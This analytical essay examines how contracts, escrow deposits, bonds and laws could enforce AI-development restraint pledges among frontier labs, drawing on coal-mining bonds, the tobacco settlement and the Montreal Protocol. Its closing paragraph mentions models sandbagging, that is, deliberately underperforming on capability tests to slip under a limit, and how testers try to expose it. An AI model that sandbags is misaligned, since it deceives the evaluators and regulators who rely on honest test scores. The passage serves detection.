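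Laboratory participants also had no choice about taking part. When people can ignore the offer of a deposit, most do. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account that returned their money after six months if they passed a nicotine test and otherwise gave it to charity. Only 11 percent opened one. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not, mainly because of the small minority who opened an account.

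### A bond in dollars

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If cheating on a pledge put a company of that size six weeks ahead, and that lead were worth six weeks of revenue, the gain would be 65 × 6/52, or $7.5 billion. To deter cheating, the deposit would have to exceed $7.5 billion if the company forfeited it after every breach, and $15 billion if it did so after half of them.

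Revenue is a crude measure of the gain. It overstates the gain because the company has to spend money to serve its customers and would have kept most of them anyway. It also understates the gain if the six weeks bring in customers who stay for years or speed up later research. Still, the result is close to the earlier conversion for a company with $40 billion of revenue, which puts the gain at $5 billion and the deposit at $10 billion at a probability of one half.

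An estimate based on a company's valuation is larger. In September, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The table applies two arbitrary assumptions to that valuation.

| Assumed gain from cheating | Gain | Deposit if every cheat loses it | Deposit if half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of revenue at $65 billion a year | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $15 billion |
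| 1 percent of a $1.4 trillion valuation | $14 billion | $14 billion | $28 billion |
| 5 percent of a $1.4 trillion valuation | $70 billion | $70 billion | $140 billion |

A deposit of $28 billion would use up nearly all the money that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise, and one of $140 billion is too large for a voluntary contract. Whether the deposit is expensive or impossible depends on how much a few weeks' lead adds to a company's value, which nobody has measured. It also depends on the length of the pledge. For a 14-day waiting period, the revenue method gives a gain of at most $2.5 billion, and so a deposit of at most $5 billion at a probability of one half.

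The largest fines that developers already face are smaller than any of these sums. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Three percent is about 11 days' revenue, or $1.95 billion on annual revenue of $65 billion. By the same formula, a fine of that size deters only gains below $1.95 billion if it is certain to be imposed, and only gains below about $1 billion if half of offenders escape it.

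The Commission also uses turnover from the previous financial year, which understates the size of a company that is growing quickly. OpenAI's run rate was just over $20 billion in 2025, and Axios reported in September 2026 that it was near $70 billion. Three percent of these figures is $0.6 billion and $2.1 billion respectively. Unlike an escrow agent, the Commission has to collect the money, perhaps after years of appeals. In any case, the fine punishes breaches of the Act rather than of a promise to slow down, so the Act is not a close substitute for a deposit.

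### When the prize outgrows the deposit

A deposit that is large enough at signing may become too small as the gain from cheating grows. Suppose the gain starts at 5 and doubles every year, and half of all cheats lose their deposits. A deposit of 15 is then large enough for the first seven months. After two years the gain is 20 and the deposit must exceed 40, so a company with only 15 in escrow can expect to profit from cheating.

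*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to place valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word. But the AI that makes it possible to break the promise may also make the country so rich that losing a deposit that looks enormous today would no longer matter to it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

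A company faces a milder version of this problem. It will not dominate other states, but a restraint pledge matters most when AI systems begin to do most of the research, and a lead at that point might be worth many times the company's present value. A bond of fixed size would therefore be most effective in the early months, when there is least to restrain.

Patell and Guest suggest letting the amount in escrow rise as the economy grows. Under the 2012 climate proposal, each country similarly makes a deposit when it ratifies the treaty and another every year until the commitment period begins. Top-ups must be made before the gain from cheating grows, however. If that gain starts at 5 and doubles each year, and half of cheats get away with it, the deposit must already be 20 during the first year and 40 during the second. A signer that refuses to top up must also lose what it has already paid,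 because otherwise it could leave the agreement without penalty.

A deposit set as a percentage of revenue would adjust automatically, although revenue would lag behind if a company kept its best models for its own research. The deposit could also be an asset whose value does not collapse when money becomes plentiful. Patell and Guest mention AI chips kept in a jurisdiction that could seize them and, more speculatively, historical artefacts. The penalty in the model by Han and colleagues has the same advantage, because a company that cheats to get a head start loses speed.

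The end of the pledge causes a similar problem. If the escrow agent returns the money on a fixed date, a developer can comply until then and race the next day with whatever it has prepared. Patell and Guest propose delaying the refund until some considerable time after a country reaches a specified level of AI, so that its rivals can be fairly confident for a period that it will hold back. A developers' contract could similarly set the refund date several months after the pledge expires. But a deposit can restrain a developer only until it is refunded, and the capital cost keeps growing until then.

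### Bonds for mines and wells

Governments have much more experience using bonds to protect against environmental damage than to enforce promises between rivals. *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed that anyone starting a risky activity should first post a bond equal to the largest damage it might plausibly cause. They would get the money back, with interest, as they showed that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than feared. Uncertainty about the damage would then cost them money, so they could profit from research that reduced it.

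Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1993), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, replied that few activities suit such bonds. Companies may lack the cash, the government may find excuses to keep it, and the law may not allow large enough penalties. Bonds work best when there are few parties, the period is fixed, outsiders can observe the parties' actions, the possible damage is well understood, and the sum is fairly small. A pledge among five developers meets the first two conditions but does badly on the others. A bond large enough to cover the worst damage AI might do is out of the question.

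American coal mining comes closer to the ideal. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires a company to post a bond before it receives a permit to mine. The bond must cover what the regulator would pay to restore the land if the company did not. The regulator releases up to 60 percent of the bond after the company has refilled and regraded the site. Because vegetation can fail late, it keeps some of the rest for at least five years after the last planting, or ten in dry regions.

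A restoration bond is set at roughly the cost of the restoration, because that is what the company would save by walking away and what the regulator would need to do the work itself. Neither reason applies to AI. The gain from cheating on a restraint pledge can only be guessed, and an escrow agent cannot use a forfeited deposit to undo six weeks of racing by a rival. The delay in refunding the bond is still worth copying.

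Evidence from the oil industry suggests that bonds change behaviour. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to have financial cover for their environmental obligations. Small producers, which could previously have escaped those costs through bankruptcy, produced less and left less damage. The rule made much less difference to large producers, which already had a lot to lose.

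### Self-bonds and failing companies

The coal law makes an exception by letting states accept a self-bond, which is a company's own promise to pay, if the company passes certain tests of financial strength. The company hands over no money and uses no outside insurer. Wyoming, the largest coal state, accepted self-bonds from most of its big producers.

Coal prices then collapsed. In May 2015 Wyoming told Alpha Natural Resources that it no longer qualified for self-bonding and had 90 days to replace its self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in early August, before the deadline. Arch Coal followed in January 2016 and Peabody Energy, the largest American coal company, in April. The three had self-bonded about $1.6 billion of restoration work in Wyoming alone. In the bankruptcy cases, the state settled for priority claims of about $260 million, or 16% of that amount.

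In the end Wyoming did not have to pay for the restoration. The companies kept mining, and Arch, Peabody and the buyer of Alpha's Wyoming mines replaced the self-bonds with outside cover as they emerged from bankruptcy. But the state had no real protection during the bankruptcies, when it needed it. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office advised Congress to consider abolishing self-bonds.

A frontier developer's unfunded promise to pay a penalty would be a self-bond. It would look safest when the company was thriving, and it would be worth little if the company was losing the race and running out of money, which is when it would be most tempted to cheat. Asking a struggling developer to replace its promise with cash might put it out of business, as Wyoming's request threatened to do to Alpha.

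Money already in escrow is much better protection, but it deters less when the company might fail, because a deposit returned to a failed company goes to its creditors, not its owners. Suppose the owners see only a 40 percent chance that the company will survive until the refund. A deposit of 10 is then worth 4 to them, less than the 5 they could gain by racing, and racing might save the company. If cheating were always punished, the deposit would have to exceed 12.5 to deter them. If half of cheats escaped, it would have to exceed 25, which a failing company could not raise.

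Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay what it owes for the harm it does. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that every AI developer would be judgment-proof in a large enough disaster. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. A company has no financial reason to guard against losses beyond those that would bankrupt it.

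Friedman proposes a law under which the rest of the industry would pay any damages that the company responsible could not. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by a formula that might include its computing power and its revenue from AI. American states already have similar funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails and collect the money from the other insurers. Because each developer could have to help pay for its rivals' mistakes, it would have a reason to watch them, press them to be careful and share safety techniques. Large law firms compete fiercely but already insure one another through companies they jointly own.

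In the running example, such a law would increase a developer's benefit from its own pacing, because the developer would bear more of the cost of a disaster. If the benefit rose from 3 to 4, the gain from cheating would fall from 5 to 4. At a probability of one half, the deposit needed would fall from 10 to 8, so the law would reduce the deposit but not replace it.

One objection is that companies may take more risks if others will pay. Friedman's main answer is that nobody else should pay until the company responsible has exhausted its own funds, so that its owners lose everything first. He allows for exceptions, since the failure of a developer with valuable safety research might do more harm than good, and would let others pay sooner if this were combined with loans that the company had to repay. A failing company is again hard to deter, because its owners have little left to lose.

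The industry's combined resources also limit how large a loss it can cover. If a disaster cost $125 billion and the company responsible could pay $25 billion, four others could cover $25 billion each, painfully but perhaps without collapsing. They could not cover $16 trillion, because five companies worth $1.4 trillion each would be worth $7 trillion together, and much less right after the disaster. Friedman accepts that the scheme also has little effect if courts rarely hold developers liable.

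Signers could put a small version of Friedman's law into a restraint contract by agreeing to cover any penalty that a bankrupt signer failed to pay. That would give them a reason to examine one another's finances before signing, but it would also make honest signers pay for a breach that had already hurt them. In a complete pledge with an unfunded penalty of 10, each of the four honest signers would lose 3 because a rival raced and another 2.5 because the rival could not pay, leaving each with 1.5 instead of 7. Friedman's law would apply to every frontier developer, whereas a company that disliked the contract could refuse to sign and keep racing.

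## Developers that stay outside the agreement

A deposit gives a signer a reason to keep its word, but it does not constrain an outsider, a developer that could have joined the pledge and has not. In the running example, an outsider gets 12 while the four developers that pace get 4 each. The four might accept that, since they would get 0 in a general race. But an outsider that keeps racing also catches up, and it takes customers and recruits along the way, which raises the cost of pacing for the others. If that cost rose from 8 to 12, the four signers would gain nothing from their pledge, and at any higher cost they would all want to end it.

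### Why unenforced agreements stay small

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would remain in an environmental treaty that no court could enforce. He counted a treaty as stable if no member would gain by leaving and no other country would gain by joining. He concluded that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource, even if those countries can punish one another over time.

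A paper from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) works through one version of his model. Each country's payoff is ωQ − cq²/2, where q is its own cut in pollution, Q is the total cut by all countries, ω is the value of each unit of Q to each country, and c sets how steeply costs rise. A country acting alone counts only its own benefit and cuts by ω/c. The k members of a treaty also count one another's benefits, so each cuts by kω/c. If one member leaves, each of the others reduces its cut to (k − 1)ω/c.

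Under these assumptions, a member of an agreement among k countries gains (ω²/c) × (k − 1)(3 − k)/2 by staying. This gain is positive for two members, zero for three and negative for any larger number, regardless of the total number of countries. The table gives the payoffs for ten identical countries, with ω = 10 and c = 0.25.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
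|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

If a fourth country joined and then left, the other three would each cut by 120 instead of 160. The fourth country would lose 2,400 from the smaller total cut but save 3,000 by cutting less itself, so it leaves. The treaty stops at three members, which together secure about 12 percent of the possible gain. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, the number of members ranges from none to all ten, but when many countries are involved, a large treaty holds only if there is little to gain from it.

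Companies have an advantage over countries because, as the FAO notes, they can sign contracts that courts enforce, though many countries ban contracts that create cartels. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, separates the temptation to stay out of an agreement from the temptation to break it after joining. Courts and deposits address the second temptation, so they could hold four developers to a pledge that would fail as a treaty.

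### How far behind the Chinese developers are

American developers worry most about outsiders from China. Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in the summer, estimates the gap at four to eight months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported estimates of three to six months from Mozilla and six to seven from Epoch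 AI. Ahmed thought the gap might grow to nine months as the US tightened its controls on chips and on distillation (training one model on another's output).

The gap looks smaller when measured by test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, but the article appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper with an interest in a low figure. Both kinds of estimate may be right, because a model that is six months old may trail by only a few points on a test where the best models score in the nineties.

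The time estimates are more useful for a pledge, because they suggest how long American signers could hold back before an outsider caught up. That time also depends on how much the outsider learns from the signers. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year, roughly twice the present lead, to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The table compares an outsider that keeps its full speed with one that would slow by half if the signers stopped, and by a quarter if they slowed to half speed.

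| Lead at the start | Signers stop; outsider learns nothing from them | Signers go at half speed; outsider learns nothing from them | Signers stop; outsider depends on them | Signers go at half speed; outsider depends on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 18 months | 36 months |

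A pledge among American companies could therefore last between a few months and about three years. Gould and Bostock forecast that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months. A six-month lead would cover that delay, but a three-month lead would do so only if the outsider slowed down too. The AI Futures Project says American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services. If so, racing ahead might hand the results to China anyway, and a slower pace with better security could leave the US with a larger lead.

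Developers that pledge restraint can also lose customers to outsiders that have not caught up with them. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), an article from Bloomberg Businessweek, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models hosted on local servers. Polsia, a San Francisco startup, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem.

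In September, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large the lead would have to be and getting no clear answer. She argues that fear of China makes every lead feel too small, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

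### Release clauses

A release clause frees the signers if an outsider does something specified in advance, such as publishing a model within three months of the signers' best. It would make developers state how large a lead is enough, which is the number Qian could not get. It also limits what a signer can lose. If an outsider's progress raised the cost of pacing to 16, each member of a four-company pledge would lose 4 by continuing to pace, and a release clause would let them all stop and lose nothing.

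The clause may even restrain the outsider, which gets 12 while the other four pace and nothing once they resume racing. The outsider therefore has a reason to stay just short of the point at which they would resume, unless it thinks it can win the race outright.

But a clause that releases signatories when any outsider crosses the line can also undo the pledge it protects. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. If 20 outsiders each had an independent 5 percent chance of crossing the line within a year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64 percent.

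Signers that expect the pledge to end soon may start racing before the outsider does. Suppose four developers have signed without deposits, and all go back to racing once they discover a breach. While the other three keep the pledge, a cheater earns at a rate of 9 instead of 4. If the others take a month to notice, keeping the pledge earns more only if its chance of lasting another month is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. If they take three months, that chance must be above 82 percent. As an outsider nears the line, the signers become less confident that the pledge will last, and one of them starts early. Deposits help if the escrow agent holds them past the release and returns them only to signers that complied until the release.

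A signer that regrets joining might also help the outsider, for example by doing little to stop it from copying the signer's models. If the contract does not name a measure and a tester, one signer will cite the 3 percent gap and another the eight months. A clause that relaxes the limits in steps would give signers less to dispute than one that ends the pledge all at once. The AI Futures Project suggests a version of this for government limits, which the US could loosen if China accelerated and tighten if China adopted similar rules.

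### A charge on outsiders: the tobacco settlement

In the running example, an outsider does 5 better by staying out than by joining, however many rivals are pacing, so a charge for staying out must exceed 5 to make joining the better choice. With a charge of 6, an outsider facing four signers gets 12 − 6 = 6, compared with 7 if it joins. For a developer whose cost of pacing is 20, the charge would have to exceed 17. Signers cannot impose such a charge on outsiders, because a contract binds only its parties, but a government can. American states have done something similar to cigarette manufacturers.

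In November 1998 the largest US cigarette companies, which held about 97.5 percent of the market, settled lawsuits by 46 states over the cost of treating smokers. According to the Michigan Legislature's *Nonparticipating Cigarette Manufacturers Escrow* (2003), the companies accepted limits on marketing and agreed to pay the states indefinitely, an estimated $206 billion through 2025. They raised prices to cover the payments, so manufacturers outside the settlement could undercut them.

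The settlement contained something like a release clause. If the signers together lost more than 2 percent of the market, and an economic consulting firm found that the settlement was a significant cause, they could pay the states less. A state could avoid the reduction by passing and diligently enforcing a model law that required every manufacturer to join the settlement or put money in escrow for each cigarette it sold in the state. These terms gave the states, which had the power to act against outsiders, a financial reason to do so.

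From 2003 the deposit was 33.5 cents a pack, before inflation. The manufacturer still owned the money and collected the interest. The state could draw on the deposit if it won a case against the company, and after 25 years the manufacturer could reclaim whatever remained. In theory, this stopped outsiders from taking quick profits and running out of money before the lawsuits arrived.

The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Certification and Escrow Requirements Associated With the Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement* (2011) describes two loopholes. The first was that escrow deposits for one year's sales were not due until 15 April of the next year, so a company that started in January could sell for nearly 16 months, deposit nothing and close down. Many of these companies were abroad, where the state found it hard to serve legal papers or collect judgments.

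The second was a refund of any deposit above the state's share of the national payments the manufacturer would have made as a signer. This was reasonable for a company selling across the whole country. But Kentucky's share was 1.76 percent, so a company that sold 100 million cigarettes only in Kentucky could deposit $1.68 million, apply for its refund the same day and leave about $30,000 on deposit. A company selling only in Michigan, whose share was 4.35 percent, would get back roughly 95 percent. Manufacturers outside the agreement therefore concentrated their sales in a few states.

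Kentucky closed the first loophole in 2003 with a public list of approved manufacturers. Distributors could not put a tax stamp on an unlisted company's cigarettes, and the state could seize any that reached shops. In 2004 the state limited refunds to the part of a deposit that exceeded what a signer would have paid on the same cigarettes, and let the attorney general collect deposits every quarter.

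| Year of sales in Kentucky | Outsiders' sales (million packs) | Deposits owed | Deposits made | Later refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 23.8 | $5.3m | $5.3m | $2.1m |
| 2003 | 141.4 | $43.5m | $40.2m | $35.7m |
| 2005 | 52.7 | $21.2m | $3.7m | 0 |
| 2009 | 25.7 | $13.7m | $9.8m | 0 |

Outsiders' sales rose sixfold in two years and then fell by more than 80 percent. The two reforms came too close together to tell which had the greater effect. Once manufacturers could no longer expect a refund, many stopped paying. Deposits fell from 92 percent of the amount owed for 2003 to 17 percent for 2005, then recovered.

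The charge did not bring many outsiders into the agreement. Of the 90 that Kentucky had approved at some point, one joined the settlement, 28 were still selling as outsiders in 2011, and the rest had left the approved list, mostly because the state removed them. This hardly mattered for cigarettes, but a law that drove an outside AI developer from the American market would protect the signers' sales while leaving that developer free to race elsewhere.

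Each state had to close the refund loophole separately, and all did except Missouri, according to the Tobacco Law Blog. Missouri's attorneys general asked for the change for more than a decade, according to Flatland's *Missouri Settles Tobacco Case*. In Michigan, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and other large manufacturers supported the amendment, while an association of independent manufacturers opposed it. Xcaliber, a manufacturer outside the settlement, claimed that Louisiana's version had destroyed its ability to compete, but a federal appeals court found no breach of antitrust law, according to Courthouse News' *Cigarette Dealer Loses Settlement Challenge*. Small AI developers would probably make the same complaint, and David Sacks has already made it about Amodei's proposals.

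The release clause worked less well than the amended escrow laws. Nobody had defined "diligently enforced", and by 2011 nearly $6.3 billion in payments to the states was in dispute. Arbitrators did not rule on the payments for 2003 until September 2013, and Missouri was among the states that lost. Some states had already agreed to settle these disputes, in a deal expected to give Philip Morris's US business a credit of about $450 million, according to CSP Daily News' *Tobacco Cos Forge Deal Over MSA Disputes*. If it took ten years to decide whether an AI pledge's release clause applied, the pledge would have ended long before the ruling.

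### Restrictions on trade

The Montreal Protocol put pressure on outsiders through trade. Its members banned imports of the listed ozone-destroying chemicals from countries that had not joined. They later banned exports of the chemicals to those countries, and imports from them of some products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer trading partners for these goods.

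In the running example, suppose each signer's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 1.5, and ignore what the signers lose. Three refusals lower it by 4.5, which is too little to make the outsider join, but four lower it by 6, so it does better by joining. Trade restrictions therefore work well with a high threshold, since they can complete a pledge that most developers have joined but do little for one that few have.

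*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². Members would control exports of AI chips and the inputs needed to make them. Countries that refused to join could face economic sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt their work on superintelligence if necessary. Countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

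Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want China to be a founding member of their proposed agreement, which no contract among American companies can achieve. They acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

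Trade restrictions would also have less force against Chinese developers than the Montreal bans had against countries that wanted to sell refrigerators. The US already limits sales of advanced chips to China, so threatening to withhold them adds little unless joining would lift the limits. Amodei wants the US to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which would rule out the most obvious reward for joining. Sales restrictions would do little about open weights, since a company can download and run a model without buying anything from the developer. Tobacco regulators could rely on distributors to refuse the stamp. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the cloud companies that host models, but a business with its own servers does not need them.

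### Payments to join

In the example, the four signers could pay the outsider to join. Each signer would then get 7 instead of 4 before the payment, a total gain of 12, and the outsider would need just over 5 to be better off joining. If each signer paid 1.5, the outsider would get 7 + 6 = 13, compared with 12 for staying out, and each signer would keep 5.5.

The paid developer ends up with more than twice as much as the others, so each would prefer to be the last to join. A deadline reduces this incentive. Under the tobacco settlement, small manufacturers that joined within about three months owed payments only on sales above roughly their existing share of the market, while those that joined later got no such allowance.

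Some outsiders would cost more to recruit than their membership is worth to the others. A developer with a pacing cost of 20 gets 12 if it stays outside a four-company pledge and −5 if it joins, so it would have to be paid 17 to join, but the others gain only 12 when it does. If the pledge could not take effect without this developer, it would not get the 12 by staying out, and a payment of just over 5 would be enough. It is therefore much cheaper to pay such a developer before the others have agreed to go ahead without it.

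The Montreal Protocol is again the best-known case of paying outsiders to join. In 1990 its members set up a fund to help poorer countries replace the banned chemicals, with a three-year budget of $160 million that would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade bans were also taking effect in those years, so the payments may be only part of the reason they joined. It is harder to imagine American companies or taxpayers paying DeepSeek to slow down, and a payment in chips would help it race if it later broke its word.

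### Whether the law has to come first

Amodei believes that only a legal mandate can ensure everyone complies. His proposed legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards the same framework.

He is right that a contract cannot reach a company that refuses to sign. In the example, a law that applied to all five developers would remove the outsider's payoff of 12, and nobody would need to choose a threshold or pay a holdout. But Finus's distinction applies to laws too. A law determines who must take part, but it still needs a penalty large enough to make them comply, and California's $1 million fines are too small for that. An American law also would not bind a Chinese developer that did not sell in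 the United States.

The main argument for starting with a contract is that companies could sign one before Congress acts. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require companies to pace with almost no preparation, but Congress had passed no such law by early December. The project thinks voluntary pacing might be feasible, though very fragile, because one defection could send every company back to racing. A contract would at least give legislators terms that companies had already tried. For example, the states' escrow laws took their rates per cigarette from the tobacco settlement.

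In the tobacco case, Kentucky passed its escrow law more than a year after the settlement and took another four years to close the loopholes, while outsiders' sales multiplied. Cigarette companies with 97.5 percent of the market could survive that delay, but developers with a six-month lead could not. They would need the rules for outsiders in place before their own restraint put them at much of a disadvantage.

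They could write this into the contract, with a pledge that runs for six months and lapses unless a law covering the other American developers has passed by then. An ordinary signer would have good reason to lobby for the law, because a lapse would return it to a race worth 0. A developer with a pacing cost of 20 would lobby against the law.

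## What counts as a breach and how it would be seen

An escrow agent can keep a deposit only if someone can show that the signer broke its promise. A promise to "slow down" is too vague to check, so the contract has to name something an outsider could observe, such as a date, a quantity of computing power or a test score. If it names the wrong thing, cheaters will escape the penalty and honest companies will sometimes lose their deposits.

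### The cost of punishing an honest company

As before, g is the gain from cheating and p is the chance that a cheater loses its deposit, D. Suppose a signer that keeps its word also loses its deposit by mistake with probability q. Cheating then adds only (p − q)D to what a signer expects to lose, so the deposit must exceed g/(p − q) instead of g/p to deter cheating.

In the running example, where g is 5, a p of 0.5 required a deposit of 10. If honest signers have a 10 percent chance of losing their deposits, the deposit must rise to 5/(0.5 − 0.1) = 12.5, and each honest signer loses 0.1 × 12.5 = 1.25 on average. This is more than the 1 that each member gains from a three-firm pledge, so that pledge is no longer worth joining. The table leaves out the cost of tying up the money, which would make every figure worse.

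| Chance that a cheater loses its deposit | Chance that an honest signer does | Deposit must exceed | Honest signer's average loss | Each gets, with 3 signers | With 4 signers | With 5 signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 50% | 5% | 11.1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 3.44 | 6.44 |
| 50% | 10% | 12.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 2.75 | 5.75 |
| 50% | 20% | 16.7 | 3.33 | −2.33 | 0.67 | 3.67 |
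| 50% | 30% | 25 | 7.5 | −6.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 2% | 13.2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 3.74 | 6.74 |

The honest signer's loss is 5q/(p − q), which depends only on the ratio of p to q. A three-firm pledge is worth joining only if a cheater is more than six times as likely to lose its deposit as an honest signer. The ratio must be above 2.25 for four firms and above about 1.7 for five.

It can therefore help to let more cheaters escape. In the last row, whoever rules on breaches demands stronger evidence, so some cheaters avoid the penalty, but very few honest signers are wrongly penalized. The deposit must be slightly more than 12.5, but a three-firm pledge is worth joining again.

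Wrongful forfeitures could also outnumber deserved ones, because most signers would probably keep their word. Suppose one signer in ten cheats, cheats are caught 50 percent of the time, and honest signers are wrongly found in breach 10 percent of the time. Then 5 percent of all signers lose their deposits for cheating and 9 percent lose them by mistake. Sharing forfeited deposits among the other signers would return these losses on average, but would also reward false accusations.

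Vague terms bring p and q closer together. Suppose the signers promise to "develop AI responsibly", and the ruling is so hard to predict that a cheater has a 50 percent chance of losing its deposit and an honest company a 40 percent chance. The deposit must then exceed 50, and honest signers lose 20 on average, far more than even a complete pledge is worth. The tobacco settlement had this weakness, and states and manufacturers spent years arguing over the phrase "diligently enforced". Honest companies would also avoid anything that might look like a breach, including safety research that resembles capability research.

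### Terms a contract could use

| Term | What the contract must define | An easy way round it | Who could see a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date for a training run | What counts as starting | Call the run further training of an old model | Employees, evaluators with computing records |
| Limit on computing power | Which calculations count | Better algorithms, or several smaller runs | Data-centre operators, evaluators |
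| Minimum share for customers | Who is a customer, and over what period | Buy back data that a customer generates | Auditors with usage records |
| Minimum share for safety work | What counts as safety work | Do capability work under a safety label | Anyone, if the company must publish the work |
| Waiting period for new models | What counts as new, and as AI research | Make small changes to an old model | Auditors who can read what the model did |
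| Capability score | The tests and who runs them | Make the model underperform | Testers with access to internal models |
| Perplexity score | The text and the units | Improve the model after pretraining | Testers with access to base models |

The easiest term to write is a start date, before which the company promises not to begin pretraining. Anthropic's pretraining delay was a promise of this kind, though no contract enforced it. But a company can use the wait to prepare data and run small experiments, then train faster once the date arrives. The contract would at least need to define how large a training job must be to count as the start.

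The size of a computing job is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, and the speed of hardware in FLOPS, the number of operations it can perform per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reports that regulatory proposals often use thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster of chips. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach the training threshold in 10⁵ seconds, or just under 28 hours.

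Companies and regulators can count training operations fairly objectively, but better algorithms let a developer train a stronger model with the same number of operations. If efficiency doubled every year, a fixed limit would allow twice as much effective training after twelve months. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given test performance with less computing power than before. The signers of a contract would have to agree to such changes in advance, because a company close to the limit would have a reason to block them.

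The AI Futures Project offered several other measures in August 2026, mainly for the US government to enforce.

One rule would require each company to spend at least 70 percent of its computing power on inference for outside customers, which means running finished models to answer their requests. Another would reserve at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability work. The project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities about as much as spending another 5 percent on capability work. Requiring 100 percent for customers would amount to a pause, although a company could stockpile training data beforehand.

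A company could get around the customer rule by having an outside firm generate training data on its models and sell the data back. The project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. The contract must also specify the period over which the 70 percent is measured. With a monthly average, a company could serve customers with all its chips for three weeks and train with all of them in the fourth.

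The safety rule is harder to check, because much research improves both safety and capabilities, and the company knows more about its own work than any regulator does. The project would therefore make the company publish the results and most of the code, so a company that used this computing power for capability research would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. But safety researchers would be reluctant to use the company's best algorithms if they had to publish them. The project suggests starting the minimum at about 5 percent, allowing approved exceptions, and raising the minimum as the rules improve.

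Another option restricts which models companies can use to build new ones. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model this way, whereas the AI Futures Project would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most when AI systems do much of the research. But the contract would have to specify whether a small update to an old model restarts the waiting period, and auditors would have to decide which of the model's tasks were AI research. Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work makes that decision harder. The AI Futures Project would also like exemptions, but would drop them if companies abused them.

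A limit on capability would come closer to what worries people about AI. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. To stay under the limit, a company could train its model to do badly on the tests, which is known as sandbagging. Testers could look for sandbagging by giving the model extra training on the same kind of task, to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the training records.

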